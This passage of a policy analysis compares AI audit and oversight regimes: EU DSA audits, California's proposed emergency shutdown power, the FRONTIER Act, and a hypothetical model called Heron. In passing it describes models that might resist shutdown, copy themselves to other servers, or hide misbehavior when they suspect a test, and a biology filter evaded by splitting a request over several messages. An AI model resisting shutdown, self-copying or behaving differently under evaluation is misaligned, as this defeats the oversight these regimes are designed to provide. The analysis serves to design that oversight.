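The EU has more experience with compulsory audits of large online platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to pay an independent organization to audit them every year. Cooley cites these audits as an earlier example of the approach Illinois has taken. The auditors check concrete duties, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, and broad ones, such as reducing risks to children and elections.

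The audit can end in a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a written response that either sets out the changes it will make or justifies not making them. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. Illinois does not require such a response.

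Platforms may remove confidential material from the public version. They must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with their reasons for each removal. The Commission can also demand information directly from the auditors. If Illinois had these rules, its Attorney General would see that Heron refused 66% of the prompts and could ask the auditor how that figure was produced.

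The first audits became public in late 2024. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, and a single failed duty could be enough for one. A platform whose only failure was a faulty advertising archive could therefore get the same overall opinion as one that had failed most of its duties. In some reports, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This avoided contradicting the regulator, but it made the audits least informative about the duties that the public had good reason to doubt were being met.

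Auditors found the concrete duties easier to assess. For example, they could test an advertising archive by searching it. But nobody had agreed on how much a platform must do to protect elections, so auditors often had to start from the platform's own interpretation of the law and its own measures of success. An AI auditor would have the same difficulty with Marl's 20 questions.

Before the DSA became law, *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned that auditors with a handful of very powerful clients could become too dependent on them. The final law bars fees that depend on the audit's result, limits a firm to ten consecutive years with one platform, and bars the auditor from selling the platform related services for 12 months before and after the audit. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

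It is hard to tell how much the reports have helped the Commission enforce the law. The Commission imposed its first DSA fine, of €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025, for misleading blue check marks, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It had opened the case in December 2023, months before the first audits were due, so an audit could not have prompted the investigation, though it could have supplied evidence. The case took almost two years, which would be far too slow for frontier models that developers replace within months.

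### California's proposed shutdown power

Fines also can't stop an attack in progress. The experts who reported to Governor Newsom in November 2026 recommended that California be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. According to Saxena (2026) in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the system must pose an imminent danger, and its developer must be unable or unwilling to contain it. If Heron's agents attacked a hospital and Calder then disconnected them, the state would have no grounds for an order.

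Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation, and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. They were due back on December 7, which would leave them 16 days. The power was still a proposal in early December, but Governor-elect Becerra also supports it, so it could become law even if lawmakers miss the deadline.

A company would have to prepare for an order. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes plans that developers would draw up with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The experts regard a complete shutdown as a last resort. Courts could review an order, but it would stay in force in the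 meantime.

The strongest reason to act before a court rules is speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and a judge might need longer than that just to understand the evidence. The power would also cover a developer that wanted to help but had lost control of its model. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California is especially well placed to act because it can legislate before Congress does and companies can't move all their researchers out of the state within months.

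The state can stop an emergency only if it knows about it. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility for the July attack eight days after it ended. California's current law requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A similar attack might not qualify. The experts would widen the reporting duty and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. Even 24 hours is a long time in a three-day attack, so the state would also need assessors inside the company who monitor for emergencies and are allowed to call officials directly.

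A mistaken order could do serious damage, because hospitals, banks and the developer's competitors may all depend on the same model, and the order would remain in force even if the company had a good case in court. Officials could also threaten a shutdown to win a concession on something else. The federal government's treatment of Anthropic shows that this risk is not just theoretical. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply chain risk. The court found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment and had denied it due process before the designation took effect.

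A state may still be able to act before holding a hearing in some cases, because that ruling involved a Defense Department that was not trying to stop an attack within hours. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials halt mining immediately when it endangered the public, with a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI shutdown law would probably be safer in court if it were limited to similar emergencies and gave companies an equally quick hearing. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger risk to California's plan than Congress overriding it.

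The law also needs to settle how much evidence is enough to justify action. Suppose that shutting down Heron completely would cost Calder and its customers $300 million, and the disaster this might prevent would cost $10 billion. On those figures alone, a shutdown would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 3%. But an official who shut down every model with a 3% chance of disaster would shut down about 32 harmless models for every dangerous one. Companies and customers would stop trusting the system long before there were that many needless shutdowns, and might hide early warnings from officials.

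A smaller intervention needs less evidence. If cutting off Heron's access to outside systems for a day would cost $10 million, the same reasoning would justify it at a 0.1% chance of disaster. Officials could order that quickly based on a credible report, while a complete shutdown would require stronger evidence that the danger was imminent and that smaller measures would fail. Any order could expire after five days unless the state persuaded a judge to extend it.

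According to Al Bayan, the experts acknowledge that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers, which is another reason speed matters. If someone steals Heron's weights, an order to Calder will disconnect the hospitals that use Heron but leave the thief's copy running.

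## Fitting a mandate onto the voluntary testing that exists

Outside evaluators were testing frontier models before any legislature required an audit, and a new law will affect what companies let them do. It could set a minimum that voluntary tests go beyond, or accept those tests as part of what the law requires. It could also give companies an excuse to end the tests, or draw away the people who run them. No compulsory audit of a frontier developer has begun in the United States, so forecasts of these effects are inferred from the wording of laws and experience in other industries.

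### What could happen to voluntary testing

A law sets a floor if companies must do the minimum and still have reasons to do more. Marl, which uses no outside evaluators, would have to let an auditor in. Calder would keep inviting its two laboratories because it learns from them, or because customers value the extra tests. But customers need to be able to tell which company did more. If both companies can say only that they "substantially complied", Calder gets little credit for its extra work.

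Recent events offer weak support for this effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised outsiders deeper access in autumn 2026, although EU duties had applied since August 2025 and Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. But the attack on Hugging Face gave both companies a separate reason to promise that access, and neither has had to spend staff time on an Illinois audit yet.

A law could also count existing tests toward the duty. Calder would save money by using one test for two purposes, and companies that now refuse outside testing might accept it to get the credit. But the test has to cover what the law requires assessors to check. A virology test can't show whether Calder's managers reviewed the results. And if every test earns the same credit, companies will choose the easiest one.

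A mandated audit would displace voluntary testing if companies came to treat the audit as all that anyone could expect of them. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as something they could buy rather than a failure to meet an obligation. The parallel with AI companies is loose, but I think it suggests that displacement is most likely where a company tests mainly to look responsible, and least likely where the tests help its engineers.

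Finally, the required work could compete with voluntary testing for the same evaluators. Suppose there are 60 qualified specialists, all busy with voluntary testing. If each of six companies needs four of them for half a year to meet a new duty, the duty takes up a fifth of the group's time that year. The EU had a similar problem with medical devices. Its stricter rules, which took full effect in May 2021, required many manufacturers to get new certificates from approved private assessors. There were too few assessors, so in 2023 the EU moved the deadlines for many older devices from 2024 to 2027 or 2028 to avoid device shortages. A narrow audit like Illinois's should draw fewer evaluators away from voluntary testing.

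### When promises become enforceable

A company that can be punished for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. Suppose Calder's framework contains 30 promises that an auditor can check, and Calder has a 3% chance of breaking each one in a given year through accident or delay. Its chance of breaking at least one is about 60%. If it cuts the list to ten promises, that chance falls to about 26%, even though its staff are no more careful.

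It's hard to tell whether this has already happened. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after California made large developers punishable for breaking their own frameworks. The timing suggests the law may have played a part, but competitive pressure explains the change at least as well.

The most direct remedy is to set minimum content for frameworks. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. If the Under Secretary decided that 20 virology questions were too few, Marl could no longer pass an audit by promising so little.

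A legal minimum for testing has drawbacks. Officials need enough expertise to set it, and a demanding test may be useless within a year. Companies may also aim only to meet the minimum. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

A legislature could also make it harder for companies to withdraw their promises. The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, would let a company change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A law could instead require 60 days' notice before a company weakens a promise, so that customers and officials could object. But a company may not make a promise that it knows will be hard to withdraw.

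The law could also let companies label some commitments as goals. The auditor would report whether the company met them, but only binding commitments would carry penalties. Calder could then keep aiming for 500 questions without risking a fine for asking 490. Marl would probably label nearly everything a goal, so this would work only alongside a binding minimum.

### When findings can reach a court

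Suppose a laboratory offers to test Heron six months before its release, when Calder could fix a fault cheaply. No law requires Calder to accept, and its lawyers may advise against it, because the laboratory's report could later help prove that Calder knew about a fault.

The concern grows when assessors have a duty to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and could refer any violation of the assessment rules to the Attorney General. The duty to report could save lives in an emergency, but it might also make a company wary of showing the same assessor an unfinished model.

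Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Anonymity would work poorly for frontier AI, because readers could often guess which of half a dozen companies a report described.

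Reduced penalties would transfer more easily to AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of a penalty when a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. Violations found through monitoring that the law already requires don't qualify.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them or if they were offered immunity. This suggests protection works best when companies also fear getting caught. But the study was about reporting violations, and inviting an outsider to look for unknown faults may be different.

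An AI law could bar regulators from fining a company for a fault found in voluntary testing, provided the company reported the fault within 14 days and fixed it before release. Officials could still act on the finding in an emergency, and injured people could still use it in court. Extending the protection to lawsuits would encourage more testing, but it might leave victims without their best evidence.

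Companies could abuse even the limited version. If Calder expected an auditor to find a fault in January, it could arrange a voluntary test in December and claim protection. The law could exclude faults that a required audit would cover, but protection would then shrink as the required audit expanded.

The FRONTIER Act has a much smaller safeguard, which would exempt material the Under Secretary receives through licensed assessments from public records requests. That would keep the material from journalists and competitors, but it wouldn't stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy. The exemption also wouldn't cover voluntary tests outside the licensed assessment.

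### External evaluation under the EU code

The EU links voluntary and compulsory assessment through a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that choose to sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

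Under that chapter, signatories evaluate models with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. A company can skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is at least about as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been adequately assessed. It can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early (the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

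The exception for similar models would spare Calder from repeating a full evaluation after a small update. It wouldn't apply if Heron scored well above the earlier model on biology tests. But Calder makes the comparison itself, so an official would have to check it.

The shortage exception is realistic, but it becomes easier to use as competition for evaluators grows. Marl could advertise for an evaluator on terms that no good laboratory would accept, then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office could reject such a search as inadequate, but a clearer rule would require the company to offer evaluators a minimum amount of time and access.

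After release, signatories also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similar models. They agree not to sue these evaluators for testing or for publishing results, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not accessing users' private data. This protects evaluators who report candidly, but it doesn't shield the company from the consequences of their findings. The American state laws have no similar protection for evaluators.

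### Credit for a federal testing agreement

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, was much more generous to developers. It would have protected them from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model.

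A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements, or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models, support evaluations of risks such as cyber and biological ones, and allow the government to release information about evaluations of models already on the market.

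The bill gave credit for the agreement but required no particular test or result. Calder could sign with CAISI and get the benefit even if CAISI never examined Heron, or examined it and found a serious fault. Read literally, the bill would then excuse Calder from showing that it had followed its own protocol. CAISI would also have been free to publish nothing, as it has apparently done for some time.

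SB 3444 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January when the current General Assembly ends unless both chambers pass it first. The Illinois audit came from a different bill, SB 315, which doesn't let a testing agreement replace the audit.

A safer version would give credit model by model. CAISI would have to finish its test of Heron, with adequate time and access, and publish at least a summary before Calder could skip the part of the required assessment that covered the same question. CAISI would need more staff for this, and companies would have a reason to complain whenever it was too busy to test their models.

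### One assessment for several governments

Calder might have to satisfy Illinois, New York and the EU in the same year. SB 3444 would have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The Medical Device Single Audit Program goes further by letting regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all use one audit of a manufacturer. Each regulator still applies its own law, and the US Food and Drug Administration can still inspect a company when it suspects a specific problem.

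The same division could work for AI. One assessor would establish the facts, such as which version of Heron it tested, how much time it had and what it found. Each government would then decide whether those facts satisfied its law. Suppose three separate assessments would cost $1 million each, and 70% of that would pay for the same fact-finding. Doing that work once would cut the total from $3 million to $1.6 million. It would also free scarce evaluators for other work.

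But if governments share one assessment, any fault it misses is missed by all of them. If three assessors work independently and each has a 20% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. With one shared assessment, it is 20%. Real assessors often use the same tests, so the benefit of having three would be smaller. A sensible compromise would be for governments to share the routine checks and each pay for a different additional test.

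Secrecy could also limit what each government sees. Calder might let a European regulator see its test results but not its source code, and the US government might object to sharing the results of hacking tests at all. The assessor could keep sensitive findings in separate files for each government, though that would reduce the savings.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create two layers of assessment, with thresholds that differ from those in the state laws. A frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit if, over three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This could cover a well-funded laboratory whose revenue is too low to trigger the Illinois audit.

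The auditor would check only whether the company complied with its framework, a slightly narrower task than in Illinois. But the bill gives the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, and neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other. A company that broke the rules could be penalized up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, so thirty days without an auditor could cost $30 million. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. These larger penalties would give companies a stronger reason to promise less in their frameworks, so the minimum requirements for frameworks matter more.

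The second layer would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess continuously whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use of models. The IVO would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the response was good enough.

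If Calder had $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years, it would face both layers. If Marl had $4 billion in revenue, it would face only the compliance audit.

"Adequate" has an unusual meaning here, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. On a simple reading, if Heron's benefits were worth $20 billion, a 10% chance of a $10 billion disaster would be acceptable. The Under Secretary could make the standard stricter when setting the minimum requirements for assessments. The bill doesn't directly require companies to carry out the IVO's recommendations, though the Under Secretary could set rules for when they must.

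The bill gives no automatic credit for voluntary tests, but it would let an IVO subcontract part of its work to specialists, who would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. SecureBio could do the biology part of Calder's assessment this way. This would use existing expertise, but a laboratory with only a few biologists might then have to cancel its voluntary tests for other companies.

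The IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Assessors might respond by recommending far more than necessary. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the industry, so Congress might at least learn of a shortage.

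### Which state laws would survive

As introduced, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A company and a state could still disagree about whether "new" covers duties that existed before the federal law.

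The clause protects developers of any AI model from state rules in these areas, while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. So Illinois could not audit Tarn, the small company whose model matches Heron at virology, and federal law would not require an audit either. California's registry of auditors might survive because its duties fall mainly on auditors, but a court would have to decide.

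The clause also has no delayed start, while companies would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors under the federal law. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their framework rules that day, but the federal rules would not apply until March 1, 2028. Congress could prevent this gap by letting each state rule continue until its federal replacement starts.

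On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and reports that she had not released the full text by November 29. Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues.

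If the federal law set only a floor, courts would have to decide which state laws are more protective. The Illinois audit covers more of a company's duties, but the federal auditor would have better access and be backed by larger penalties. If a court compared the laws as a whole, the Illinois audit might be preempted. If it compared them clause by clause, Calder might have to follow the stricter parts of each. Congress could avoid years of litigation by listing the state laws that remain in force, or by letting one audit satisfy both governments wherever the two audits cover the same questions.

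OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including compulsory outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also backed Illinois' audit requirement and California's two laws on assessors while asking Congress for national standards.

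Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a severe, near-term danger. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws.

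Trade groups mostly want one set of national rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, says lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggests using international standards bodies. His concern about conflicting definitions is reasonable, since the federal and state thresholds already differ, but a consistent national rule isn't much use to the public if it is weak.

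In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in an earlier House draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's Doug Fiefia, a Republican who signed it, says "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than that draft, but it has no expiry date. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a bill that stops states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

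*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a floor vote in December. The bill, like the American AI Security Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads a privacy group, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. States designing audits for 2027 therefore can't count on having a federal system to fit them into.

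### One release under four regimes

Suppose Calder releases Heron 2 on June 1, 2029, with six faults in the model or in the company's practices. Under voluntary testing alone, Calder gives one biology laboratory 20 business days with the model. The yearly audit works as in Illinois, and the auditor arrives in January 2030. The review before release follows the American AI Security Act, and the NSA takes 30 days. The last column shows the result if all three apply.

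| Fault | Voluntary testing | Yearly audit | Review before release | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can get past the biology filter by splitting a request over several messages | Found before release | Missed | Found before release | Found twice |
| Heron 2 can explain a weapons step that only classified records show to be important | Missed | Missed | Found before release | Found once |
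| Calder skipped a hacking test that its framework promises | Missed | Found in January | Possibly noticed | Found by January |
| In August, Calder loosens a filter after customers complain | Missed | Found only if the framework requires a test first | Missed, unless the change counts as substantial | Depends on the framework and the law's definitions |
| Calder's internal test environment has an open connection to the internet | Missed | Found only if the framework promises isolation | Possibly noticed | Possibly noticed |
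| Heron 2 hides misbehavior when it suspects a test | Probably missed | Missed | Probably missed | Probably missed |

Voluntary testing reliably finds one fault, the audit finds one and the review finds two. Together they find three different faults, because the laboratory and the NSA both find the weak filter. These totals depend on the faults chosen for the example, but the reasons faults are missed would apply to other releases too. The laboratory doesn't see the company's records, the auditor doesn't test the model, and the NSA has finished its work by August.

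The regimes also differ in what happens after a problem is found. If only the laboratory finds the weak filter, Calder decides whether to repair it. The NSA can generally require the repair before release. The auditor's finding about the skipped test could lead to a penalty, but customers will have used Heron 2 for seven months by then.

Some of the work is done twice. The laboratory and the NSA both need a version of Heron 2 without filters and help from the same engineers. Testing takes 58 days if they work one after the other and 30 if they work at the same time. Calder also has to prepare its test records for both the NSA and the auditor. The second biology test is still useful as a check on the first, but the NSA could rerun a sample of the laboratory's questions and spend the rest of its time on classified ones.

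More tests of the same kind wouldn't reliably catch the other three faults. Catching them requires inspections of test environments, a wider definition of a modified model, and deeper access to the company.

The assessors may also learn little from one another. If the NSA makes Calder remove the weapons step from Heron 2, the reason may stay classified. The laboratory then won't know to look for the same problem in Heron 3, unless some of its biologists have security clearances.
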